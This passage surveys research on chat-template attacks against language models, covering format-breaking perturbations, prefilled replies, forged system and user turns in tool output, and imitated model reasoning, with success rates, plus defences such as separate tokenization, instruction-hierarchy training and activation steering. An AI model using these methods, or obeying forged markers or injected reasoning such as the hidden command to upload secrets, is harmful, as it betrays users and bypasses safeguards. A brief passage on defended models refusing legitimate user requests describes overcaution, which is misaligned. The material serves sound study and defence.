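Attacks on the template also work as experiments, because each one changes some of the patterns the model learned in chat training. Attacks that break the format show how much refusal depends on it. Attacks that forge a new turn, or imitate a role's style without its markers, show what leads a model to give text more authority than its source should have.

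### Breaking the format

In *Single Character Perturbations Break LLM Alignment*, Lin, Brown and colleagues (2025) report that one space added after the template, just before the reply, can make a model answer harmful requests. They discovered this through a mistake in another experiment, then tested 14 open-weight models on 100 requests from AdvBench. They counted any reply without a refusal phrase as harmful, and a manual check of 80 replies agreed in 74 cases. The space raised the share of harmful replies from 3% to 100% in Vicuna 7B, from 22% to 79% in Mixtral 8x7B and from 0% to 37% in Qwen2 72B. It had no effect on two Llama 2 models and raised the share in Llama 3 8B only from 0% to 3%.

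Lin and colleagues trace the effect to the models' initial training. Tokenizers usually join a space to the word that follows it, so a space on its own is a rare token. In 10,000 passages of web text, the next token after a lone space was a number at least 96% of the time for five of the six tokenizers they examined. The space may therefore prompt a numbered list where the model would otherwise refuse. With the space, 98% of replies from Guanaco 7B, 97% from Mistral 7B and 82% from Vicuna 7B began with a number, while none did without it. Other affected models switched to starting replies with punctuation or more whitespace, so the explanation covers only some of the models.

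It also doesn't explain why Llama 2 resists, since Vicuna 1.5 starts from the same base model and uses the same tokenizer. The difference must come from chat training or the template. Llama 2 may resist partly because its replies to these requests already began with whitespace, so the added space may have been the token the model would have generated next anyway. But Mistral's replies normally began with whitespace too, and the extra space still turned many of them into lists.

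Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *ChatBug*, also used AdvBench but made larger changes to the format. They removed every marker in one test and replaced the model's template with one from OpenAI in another. The table gives the percentage of replies without a refusal phrase for the four open models that appear in both studies. The results for the added space come from Lin and colleagues, whose figures for the normal template were within 3 points of those shown.

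| Model | Normal template | Space added | All markers removed | OpenAI's template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 5.6 | 100 | 90.6 | 52.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 24.0 | 58 | 65.2 | 12.9 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.4 | 0 | 17.1 | 5.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 1.1 | 3 | 65.4 | 1.3 |

Llama 3's resistance to the space therefore didn't show general robustness, because the model stopped refusing most requests once the markers were gone. Some of these replies were probably harmless continuations of the user's text. But Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier that doesn't depend on refusal phrases, still judged 50.0% of Llama 3's replies harmful, compared with 40.4% of Vicuna's.

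The last column suggests that models don't always learn safety for only one format. Llama 3 refused almost as reliably with OpenAI's template as with its own, and Mistral refused more often with OpenAI's. For these two models, refusal seems to depend on some recognisable sign that an assistant is about to answer, but not on the exact markers from training. Vicuna and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 depended more on their own formats. GPT-3.5 failed to refuse 86.2% of requests in Vicuna's template and 86.5% with no markers. How well refusal carries over to a new format evidently depends on the model's chat training.

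Zhao and colleagues also used AdvBench in their deletion test. Llama 3 refused 58.9% of requests when they removed only the tokens after the instruction, but about 35% when they removed all markers. Llama 2 refused about 85% and 83% in the same two conditions. The opening markers may therefore support refusal in Llama 3 but hardly matter in Llama 2, although the two studies may have used different system messages and lists of refusal phrases.

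Jiang and colleagues also extended the user's text into the assistant's turn, so that the reply already began with a few agreeable words. The classifier labeled 84.2% of Llama 3's replies and 36.4% of Llama 2's as harmful. One version of the attack produced harmful replies to between 48.1% and 91.0% of requests on four commercial models from 2023 and 2024. The attack works because the first few words of a reply largely determine whether the model refuses, a weakness that Qi and colleagues measured. The template makes the attack possible because it marks the point after which the model treats text as its own.

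Single characters can have a similar effect in that position. The space didn't weaken refusal in Claude 3.5 Sonnet or GPT-3.5 Turbo, but other characters raised the share of replies without a refusal phrase from 0% to as much as 33% in Claude and from 19% to 58% in GPT-3.5. These figures may be too high, because gibberish also counts as harmful in this measure, and in open models characters other than the space led to gibberish more often.

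### Forging a new turn

An attacker who controls only a web page can't remove the template but can add an imitation of it. In *ChatInject*, the attacker's text arrives in a tool result and contains a forged system message followed by a forged user message with the harmful instruction. The paper compares this attack with the same words in plain text on AgentDojo. The table gives attack success rates in per cent, where the forged messages use each model's own template.

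| Model | Plain text | Forged template |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 17.5 | 54.8 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.3 | 51.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.0 | 17.2 |
| GLM-4.5 | 0.3 | 20.3 |
| Kimi K2 | 5.9 | 29.3 |
| Grok-2 | 6.1 | 19.3 |
| **Average** | **5.18** | **32.05** |

gpt-oss-120b almost never followed the plain instruction, so it had either learned to reject such requests or recognised that they came from a tool. The forged turn made the same request succeed in about half of the attempts.

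A second version of the attack fakes a whole conversation in which an assistant has already discussed and agreed to the attacker's request. On InjecAgent, the benchmark that Zhan and colleagues also used, these conversations succeeded 7.7% of the time on average when speaker names were in plain text, and 52.3% when the same messages were wrapped in forged markers. The persuasive content therefore had little effect on that benchmark until the markers made it look like real conversation history. The plain version did better on AgentDojo than on InjecAgent, averaging 20.0%, compared with 39.0% for the version with forged markers.

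A forged template usually has to resemble the model's own to work. On InjecAgent, GLM-4.5 followed the attacker's instructions in 57.2% of cases when the markers were its own, but in at most 0.3% when they came from any other model. Kimi K2, however, followed 53.7% of attacks in Qwen's template, compared with 67.3% in its own. In general, attacks using another model's template succeeded more often when the two templates were more similar by *ChatInject*'s measure, which is based on hidden states.

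Companies keep the templates of their commercial models secret, but attackers can borrow one from a related open model. On AgentDojo, the attack success rate against GPT-4o rose from 6.4% with plain text to 40.1% with the gpt-oss template, and the rate against Grok-3 rose from 8.2% to 37.0% with Grok-2's template. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro, the template of Google's open Gemma 3 raised the rate only from 8.2% to 10.3%. The researchers infer that many commercial templates resemble those of their open relatives, but the models may instead recognise common markers from their training text. Outsiders also can't tell whether the companies' servers encode the forged markers as reserved tokens, which Zhan and colleagues found makes a large difference in some models.

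*ChatInject* attributes the attack's success to the instruction hierarchy, which leads a model to rank the forged system and user messages above tool output. The order of messages may also contribute, because chat models learn to answer the latest user message and the forged one comes after the real one. Qwen3-235B completed 50.9% of users' tasks when the injected instruction was plain text but only 28.3% when it had forged markers, which is consistent with the model answering the forged message instead of the original request.

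The researchers also measured attention from the last token of the prompt. Adding the template raised the attacker's share of the attention given to the two instructions from 47.4% to 54.5% in Qwen3 and from 48.6% to 67.9% in gpt-oss. They present this shift as the mechanism behind the attack, but the evidence is only correlational, because a model that is about to carry out an instruction will tend to attend to it regardless of why it follows that instruction.

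### Imitating the model's own reasoning

*ChatInject* also tried adding a single word of agreement inside forged reasoning markers. This raised success in five of six comparisons, by up to 12 points. Ye and colleagues left out the markers and relied on style alone. They had a language model write a paragraph that sounded like the target's private reasoning and concluded that a fictitious policy allowed the harmful request. They put this paragraph in the user's message with the request and sent it once, without adjusting it to the target's response.

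Six OpenAI models complied with at most 4% of the 313 harmful requests in the StrongREJECT set when given the requests alone or with standard jailbreaks. With forged reasoning, both gpt-oss models and o4-mini complied with more than 80%, and the three GPT-5 models with 17% to 52%. The average across the six was about 60%. The attack also worked on models from other companies, with success rates of 92% on GLM-4.6, 84% on Kimi K2 and 74% on MiniMax-M2. The same language model wrote the forgeries and judged the replies, which could bias the results, but the increase over the baseline is too large for small grading errors to explain.

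In a second experiment, the models acted as agents with command-line access. A user asked them to summarize a web page that contained a hidden command to upload a file of secrets. The command alone succeeded in 0% to 2% of attempts, except on gpt-oss-20b, where the rate was 26%. Adding forged reasoning raised the rate to between 56% and 70% on every model, even though the user had warned the agent about malicious commands in the page. Ye and colleagues found that the command scored 51% as user text and the forged reasoning scored 84% as the model's own reasoning, although both were in tool output.

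The forged paragraph's argument, rather than its style, might have persuaded the models. To test this, the researchers replaced the argument with absurd ones, such as permission based on what the user was wearing. These succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 63% for plausible arguments. They then had the language model rewrite the forgeries in ordinary prose while keeping the argument, and success fell from 61% to 10%.

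These two results are much stronger together. Any loss of persuasiveness from the rewriting can hardly explain a fall of 51 points if an absurd argument works almost as well as a plausible one. The experimenters also changed the style themselves, so the fall is causal evidence that style affects compliance.

Smaller changes to the style had smaller effects. Replacing one phrase characteristic of the model's reasoning lowered success from 61% to 42%, turning clipped fragments into full sentences lowered it to 26%, and replacing "we" and "us" lowered it only to 58%. Changes that reduced a paragraph's role score more also tended to reduce its success more. Ye and colleagues attribute these rates to gpt-oss-20b, but they report more than 80% success for that model elsewhere, and 61% is close to the average for all six models. The success rates may therefore come from a different group of models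 than the role scores.

The agent experiment has no such control for style. It compared a command alone with the same command plus forged reasoning, so part of the increase could come from adding a justification in any style. The results on StrongREJECT make style the more likely cause, but repeating the experiment with the reasoning in ordinary prose would settle the question.

### Does role confusion cause attacks to succeed?

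Ye and colleagues claim that style affects an attack's success by changing which role the model assigns to the text. For the StrongREJECT attacks on gpt-oss-20b, they measured how strongly each forged paragraph scored as reasoning and grouped the attacks by score. The attack success rate rose from 9% in the lowest-scoring group to 90% in the highest.

The rise is steep, but the makeup of the sample accounts for some of it. The 626 attacks are a styled and a rewritten version of each of the 313 requests. Styled versions have high scores and usually succeed, while rewritten ones have low scores and usually fail. Mixing them would produce a rising curve even if the score didn't predict success within either version. Separate curves for the two versions would show whether it does. In Mogford's smaller replication, the score no longer predicted success once he compared texts of the same style.

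The curve for agents doesn't have this problem. It comes from 1,000 attempts on gpt-oss-20b that combined the 212 framings of one fixed command with ten web pages. Success rose from 2% among the commands that scored lowest as user text to 70% among those that scored highest. Ye and colleagues then checked whether the score still predicted success after accounting for the role that each framing named. Their fitted model was:

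$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = -2.16 + 6.01\,u + 0.84\,d_{\text{user}} - 0.64\,d_{\text{tool}}$$

$p$ is the probability of success, and $u$ is the command's score as user text, from 0 to 1. The term $d_{\text{user}}$ is 1 if the framing names the user and 0 otherwise, and $d_{\text{tool}}$ does the same for tools. If the framing names the assistant, both terms are 0, and the predicted success rate is 17% at a score of 0.1 and 70% at 0.5.

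So the score predicts more than the named role does. But at the same score, framings that name the user still have 2.3 times the odds of success of those that name the assistant. Either the probe measures the model's role representation imperfectly, or the framing also affects compliance in some other way, such as by making the command stand out from the rest of the page.

Style or framing could still raise both the score and compliance, with no causal link between the two. More experiments on the text can't easily rule this out, because every change to the wording may affect both. To test for a causal link, researchers have to change the role representation while keeping the text the same.

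In *CounterSteer*, Russinovich (2026) steered models' hidden states along an axis between user text and tool text. This changed attack success in gpt-oss-20b but not in Qwen3-30B. Both of Ye and colleagues' curves come from gpt-oss-20b, so the result supports a causal reading of their relationship in that model but counts against extending it to every model. Qwen3-30B showed the same kind of role confusion in Ye and colleagues' tests, yet moving its hidden states along the role axis apparently didn't affect whether it obeyed the attacks.

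Qwen's behaviour can still be steered, despite the null result. Russinovich also took the difference between hidden states on injected instructions that a model followed and on ones it resisted. Adding this vector raised attack success by 14 points in Qwen3-30B and by 11 to 22 points in gpt-oss-20b, while random vectors never raised it. Qwen's hidden states at the injected text therefore do affect whether it obeys, but the feature responsible doesn't seem to be the role that the probe measures. Qwen may also represent roles in a form that the axis didn't capture.

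*Readable Before Actionable* reports a similar test on Qwen 2.5 7B, using a direction in the model's hidden states that separates instructions from data. On 192 AgentDojo runs, half of them hijacked, this direction distinguished hijacked from resisted runs with a score of 0.835, where 0.5 is chance. On a simpler set of tasks, reducing the hidden state's component along this direction at layer 24 lowered attack success from 46% to 26%, and the model did just as well on harmless tasks.

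However, another result in the same paper makes it doubtful that this direction represents only role. The researchers ran Qwen on pairs of direct user requests, one for the weather and one for a calculation, and swapped only the component along the role direction. At layers 18 to 22, this changed the model's choice of tool in 82% to 98% of cases. Both requests came from the user, so role can't explain the change, and in these late layers the direction must also carry information about what the model will do. At layers 8 to 16, where the role was already readable, the same swap never changed the choice.

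Imitating a role's style causes attacks to succeed, at least for forged reasoning on the tested models. Internal role confusion predicts success well in gpt-oss-20b and probably contributes to it there, but the Qwen results cast doubt on whether it works the same way in every model. A more direct test would keep the styled text and steer only its role score back to the level of ordinary user text. If success then fell from about 60% towards 10%, as it did after rewriting, the role representation would account for most of the effect of style.

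### Newer models

The models in these attack studies date from 2025 or earlier, and some from 2023, so the attacks' success rates can't be assumed to apply to current systems. Ye and colleagues expect further safety training to make models better at detecting forged reasoning. A model could improve either by learning to tell its own reasoning from an imitation or by learning to distrust this kind of text. Measuring role scores before and after the training would help distinguish the two. If the forgery still scored as reasoning but no longer worked, the model would have learned to recognise the attack while still confusing the forgery with its own reasoning.

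*I Think, Therefore I Attack* (2026) covers newer models and examines injected reasoning in agents. It reports that how strongly a model responds to reasoning tags varies independently of how strongly it responds to the voice of the text. This fits the idea that markers and style are partly separate signals, and it means that a model's resistance to one kind of forgery does not reliably predict its resistance to the other. Tags still affected models that no longer use them for their own reasoning, including GLM 5.3. The attacks could also succeed without any tags.

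Russinovich's tests suggest that ordinary prompt injection also remains a problem for open models. Without a defence, attackers achieved their goal in 10% to 49% of AgentDojo attempts across five models, including Llama 3.1 8B and the newer Gemma 4 31B. These figures cover prompt injection in general, so they don't show how much of the weakness comes from forged markers or imitated style.

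## Can role boundaries be made to hold?

Developers can try to enforce role boundaries during tokenization, training or generation, or in the vectors that enter the model's first layer. Each kind of defence relies on an assumption about how roles work inside the model, and the attack experiments give reason to doubt some of these assumptions.

### Encoding untrusted text as ordinary tokens

The simplest defence encodes everything from users, web pages and tools as ordinary tokens, so that only the application can produce reserved markers. This works only if a forged marker gets its authority from the reserved token. Judging by the identity gap, that is largely true of Llama, GLM and Seed-OSS but not of Qwen3-8B. The defence also has no effect on forged reasoning that contains no markers.

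Hugging Face's option splits only the tokens that a model's configuration declares special, and many configurations don't declare the markers around tool calls and tool results. Zhan and colleagues checked the 400 most-downloaded chat models on Hugging Face, which share 67 distinct tokenizer configurations. In 33 of these, covering 255 models, the option leaves intact at least one such marker that an attacker could insert. It leaves none intact in Llama 3.1 and gpt-oss.

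The researchers then forged a tool result using only the uncovered markers. In the four models they tested, keeping the reserved tokens raised the attack's success rate by 9 to 20 percentage points. The forged tool result had a success rate 18 to 51 points lower than a forged system message, but most untrusted text arrives through tool results.

Hugging Face's template function can't handle typed markers correctly if the software assembles the whole prompt as text before tokenizing it, because a typed marker is then identical to one from the template. Willison had expected the function to handle them correctly, though he wanted confirmation. To keep the two kinds of marker distinct, Zhan and colleagues built an encoder that tokenizes trusted and untrusted text separately and doesn't check for reserved markers in the untrusted part. It changed no tokens in 545 ordinary tool outputs, so it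 shouldn't hurt performance on normal traffic. Agents completed 69.0% of harmless tasks with it and 64.9% without it, a difference that is probably noise. The application must keep track of which text is untrusted.

Zhan and colleagues also tested the defence against an attacker who adapts to it. They chose the best attack for each model on one set of cases and measured its success on another. The table gives success rates for harmful actions, in per cent.

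| Model | No defence | Defence, attacks fixed in advance | Defence, adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 85.7 | 74.9 | 81.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98.0 | 52.8 | 92.2 |
| GLM-4.5 | 72.0 | 26.3 | 70.4 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 84.8 | 33.0 | 72.6 |

The defence lowers attack success by 11 to 52 points against fixed attacks, but by only 2 to 12 against the adaptive attacker. It is still worth using because it requires few resources and stops the standard forgery on three of the four models, but it doesn't create a boundary that holds against an informed attacker.

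### Training models to rank roles

Wallace and colleagues (2024) trained a model to follow an instruction hierarchy by fine-tuning it on invented conflicts between instructions. According to *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026), this made the model more robust to such conflicts. Chen and colleagues' StruQ, SecAlign and Meta SecAlign instead train models to ignore any instruction that appears inside data, a simpler rule because the model doesn't have to judge whether two instructions conflict. Both approaches rely on training to teach a model to use a text's source when deciding what to do with it.

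OpenAI's more recent version of hierarchy training starts from a precise rule. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, order the roles as system, developer, user and tool. They begin with the set $B_0$ of all possible replies and narrow it one role at a time:

$$B_i = \begin{cases} B_{i-1} \cap C_i & \text{if some reply is in both sets} \\ B_{i-1} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

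Here $C_i$ is the set of replies that the instructions of role $i$ allow. Suppose the system message bans the word "pixel" and the user asks for a definition of it. A reply that defines a "picture element" satisfies both instructions. If the user insists on seeing the banned word, no reply satisfies both, and the model should ignore that demand.

Each training task pairs a high-priority instruction, such as keeping a PIN secret, with a short program that checks whether the reply obeys it. An attacker model without safety training writes a lower-priority message meant to make the model being trained break the instruction. The attacker tests drafts on the current version of that model and revises them, so the attacks get harder as training goes on. Reinforcement learning then rewards replies that pass the check. The tasks themselves are easy, so a failure usually means the model mishandled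 the conflict between instructions.

A model could also score well by refusing whenever it sees a password. To prevent this, some tasks present a harmless request that looks forbidden and count a refusal as a failure. When the researchers left these tasks out, the model's helpfulness score on safety tests fell from 77.3% to 61.3%.

The training raised GPT-5-Mini's average robustness across 16 tests from 84.1% to 94.1%. Robustness rose from 44% to 100% on OpenAI's own fixed set of prompt injections, but only from 88% to 91% on CyberSecEval 2, a public benchmark. The model also became slightly worse at general conversation, with its win rate against the older model o1 falling from 71% to 66%.

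In a more demanding test, 127 people could revise their attacks as often as they liked and shared a bounty, usually $510, for breaking a given model on a given type of task. They succeeded in 36.2% of assignments against the original model and 11.7% against the trained one, despite making more attempts on the trained one (an average of 52, compared with 33). When a second copy of the trained model checked each reply, success fell to 7.1%. This is good evidence that the training helps against attacks people invent on the spot. However, the assignments used the same types of task as the training, so they don't show how well the model would resist new attacks on unfamiliar tasks.

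Guo and colleagues also trained an attacker model against the finished defender. The attacker's success rate started low and climbed throughout training, though more slowly when the second copy checked the replies. The defence therefore makes attacks take more effort, but the experiment showed no point at which more training stopped helping the attacker.

### Labelling every token with its role

Instead of relying on markers at the edges of a message, several defences add a role signal to every token. *Instructional Segment Embedding* (2024) does this with a second table of learned vectors, one for each of four levels in the hierarchy:

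$$e_m = E^{\text{token}}[x_m] + E^{\text{segment}}[h_m]$$

The first term is the usual vector for token $x_m$, and the second depends only on the level $h_m$ of the message that contains the token. The word "send" therefore enters the first layer with one vector in a user's message and another in a web page. The application assigns the level, so an attacker can't change it by typing. The model learns the level vectors during instruction tuning, along with its other parameters. *ASIDE* (2025) also separates instructions from data in the vectors that enter the model.

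Wang and colleagues put the signal in the position numbers, which a model uses to compute attention between tokens. Their method, position-enhanced fine-tuning, leaves a gap of fixed size $d$ between the system message and the user's message:

$$p' = \begin{cases} p & \text{for system tokens} \\ p + d & \text{for user tokens} \end{cases}$$

In their example, the system message says "Extract verbs from input" and the user's message starts with "Translate". With a gap of 512, the numbers change as follows:

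| Text | Usual positions | With the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Start marker and system header | 0–3 | 0–3 |
| "Extract verbs from input" and end-of-turn marker | 4–8 | 4–8 |
| User header | 9–11 | 521–523 |
| "Translate" | 12 | 524 |

The order within each message stays the same, so the model can still process the sentences normally. But every user token is now more than 512 positions from every system token, however short the messages are. The researchers then fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B with these position numbers on their attack-free examples, updating only the weights that determine which tokens the attention heads attend to. They tried five gap sizes and chose 512 for Llama and 256 for Gemma, based on performance on separate examples.

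The table shows the percentage of attacks each model resisted. Extraction attacks are attempts to obtain the system message, and hijacking attacks are attempts to make the model output "Access Granted".

| Model | Attack | Ordinary fine-tuning | Marker vectors also trained | Position gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Extraction | 33 | 35 | 62 |
| Llama 3 8B | Hijacking | 33 | 32 | 37 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Extraction | 70 | 75 | 92 |
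| Gemma 2 9B | Hijacking | 37 | 37 | 50 |

The gap helped far more than training the markers' vectors, which fits the idea that a signal on every token is easier to learn from than one at the boundary. Accuracy on ordinary password checks fell only from 98% to 96% or 97%. But at least half of the hijacking attacks still worked on each model. The gap raised Llama's resistance to one easier set of attacks from 86% to 94%, but lowered its resistance to another easier set from 90% to 85%.

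Better training data had a larger effect than the gap. Adding the swapped system and user examples raised Llama's resistance to hijacking to 72% without any gap. But those examples left the model relying on position, and the gap still helped when general sentences came before the main task in the system message.

The tests covered only two roles in a fixed order. An agent's conversation alternates between user messages, replies and tool results, and a single gap can't label all of these. A vector for each level is a more natural way to label them.

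Neither method guarantees that the model will use the new signal. Ye and colleagues found that tool markers shift a model's role representation only slightly when the style of the text suggests another role. A vector added to every token could have the same weakness unless training includes enough examples in which style and role disagree.

### Checking for harm during the reply

Another approach is to check the reply for harm, since the model may misjudge the prompt. Leong and colleagues found that safety in several models depends heavily on the template tokens before the reply. They reasoned that the harm signal at those tokens could still be useful during the reply if something checked it and acted on it.

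They first tested whether the probes they had built at the template could recognise harm in a reply. In Llama 3 8B, a probe from the end of the template in layer 14 stayed fairly accurate over the first 50 tokens of the reply. They then used such a probe $d$ to monitor the hidden state $x$ at each new token:

$$x \leftarrow \begin{cases} x + \alpha d & \text{if } x \cdot d > \lambda \\ x & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

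If the harm reading exceeds the threshold $\lambda$, the method adds more of the harm direction, with strength $\alpha$, to push the model towards refusing. Otherwise it leaves the state unchanged. The table gives attack success rates in per cent.

| Model | Attack | Without the method | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | Fixed role-playing prompt | 89.3 | 0.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Machine-generated strings | 62.3 | 5.7 |
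| Gemma 2 9B | Repeated rewriting | 94.3 | 11.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | Fixed role-playing prompt | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | Machine-generated strings | 29.6 | 3.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | Repeated rewriting | 56.6 | 16.2 |

These are large reductions for a method that needs no training. They also agree with Chua and colleagues' finding that the harm signal can return during a reply even when an attack has hidden it in the prompt. But the comparison includes only attacks, so a model that always refused would score even better, and the comparison doesn't measure how often the method would interrupt harmless replies.

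Leong and colleagues call the method a proof of concept and acknowledge that it leaves the learned shortcuts in place. An attacker who knows about the probe can look for wording that keeps its reading low. Zhao and colleagues' detector, which reads harm at the end of the user's text, has the same weakness. The method also offers little protection against many prompt injections. Forwarding an email is harmless when the user asks for it, so a probe for harmful content has nothing to detect when the same request comes from a web page.

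### Do defended models perceive roles or recognise attacks?

Ye and colleagues argue that current defences mostly teach models to memorise attacks. Suppose a web page contains a command to upload a file of secrets. One model could ignore the command because it identifies the text as coming from a tool, whatever the wording. Another could ignore it because it recognises requests for secret files as a common attack. Both would do well on a benchmark of familiar attacks, but only the first would do well against a new one.

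They cite work by Nasr and colleagues in which human attackers reached success rates near 100% against models with nearly perfect benchmark scores. They also found in their own experiments that models often represent injected text as the role it imitates.

They also think memorisation has drawbacks even when it works. A model that learns to distrust text that sounds like reasoning, but can't tell where the text came from, has to distrust its own reasoning too. Its actions may then follow less closely from its reasoning, which makes that reasoning less reliable for people monitoring the model. A model that treats every upload request as suspicious will sometimes refuse its own user. Its actions then depend more on its own judgment of what to allow than on the user's authority.

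The drawbacks are plausible, but the evidence for memorisation is less direct than Ye and colleagues suggest. As with conflicts between system and user messages, a successful attack doesn't show whether the model misidentified a role or identified it correctly but didn't act on it. The role probes also measured only released models, which had already had safety training. Without measurements from before that training, the results show that role perception was still imperfect afterwards, but not whether the training improved it.

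The best direct evidence comes from Wang and colleagues' test on GPT-3.5. Hierarchy training made the model refuse almost equally often whether the system or the user lifted a restriction, as we would expect from memorisation. But the test used only 50 examples and an old model that the researchers had fine-tuned themselves.

Guo and colleagues offer the strongest reply to Ye and colleagues. They trained a model on simple rules about words, formats and passwords, yet it became better at resisting injected commands in tool results and at following safety policies. It also improved against fake system messages and other attacks kept out of training, so memorized attacks can't explain the improvement.

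Guo and colleagues put adversarial text only in lower-priority roles, because this keeps their checking programs valid. A model can therefore earn the reward through a general habit of recognising manipulation, ignoring anything that sounds like an attempt to override an instruction without using the text's role. Wang and colleagues had criticised earlier training and evaluation for allowing this shortcut. One of Guo and colleagues' results also suggests that the model didn't learn the whole hierarchy. Robustness rose from 84% to 95% in conflicts between system and user, but stayed at 86% in conflicts between system and developer.

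A model that detects most attempts at manipulation is useful even if it can't identify who wrote them. But without that information, it will probably follow injected commands that sound like ordinary requests and ignore legitimate system messages that sound like overrides.

### Testing whether a boundary has changed

Guo and colleagues released their training tasks, so researchers could use them to train an open-weight model and test it before and after training. The first test would repeat Wang and colleagues' comparison, placing the same override in the user's message and in the system message.

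The second would use role probes, which Ye and colleagues propose to check whether a defence changes how a model represents roles or only adds patterns for it to recognise. Neither Guo and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues used such probes on their models.

The probes may need to be improved first. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) describes an experiment, which it calls exploratory, with similar probes for Qwen and Gemma models. The probes were trained on 630 documents and applied to untrusted text in user messages. The average systemness of that text gave detection scores between 0.63 and 0.82, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A signal this noisy could reveal a large change in a group of examples, but it would be a poor basis for blocking individual messages.

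Zhan and colleagues suggest applying their comparison of reserved and split markers to StruQ, SecAlign and Meta SecAlign. If a defended model resists split markers but still responds to reserved ones, the training has reduced the effect of text that looks like a marker without weakening the effect of the reserved tokens themselves.

Tests of behaviour also need attackers that adapt to each defence. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train a small language model as a separate attacker for each target, including the undefended model. This makes the comparison fair, because otherwise a drop in attack success could just mean that the attack was designed for a different model.

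Developers can also train models on such attacks. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an automated attacker that generates attacks for this purpose. One of them contains fake reasoning that cites a fictitious policy, much like Ye and colleagues' forgeries. Training on these examples should help models resist this kind of forgery. If Ye and colleagues' account is right, it could also make a model trust its own reasoning less, so an evaluation should check whether the model still acts on its own conclusions.

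Some defences don't rely on the model to tell roles apart. Zhan and colleagues cite a system by Debenedetti and colleagues that isolates untrusted data from the part of an agent that decides which actions to take. An agent that only has to summarise a web page doesn't need permission to upload files, and software outside the model can enforce that limit whichever role the model assigns to the text. Defence is harder when the user's task requires the same action that an attacker wants, such as sending an email whose contents depend on what the web page says.
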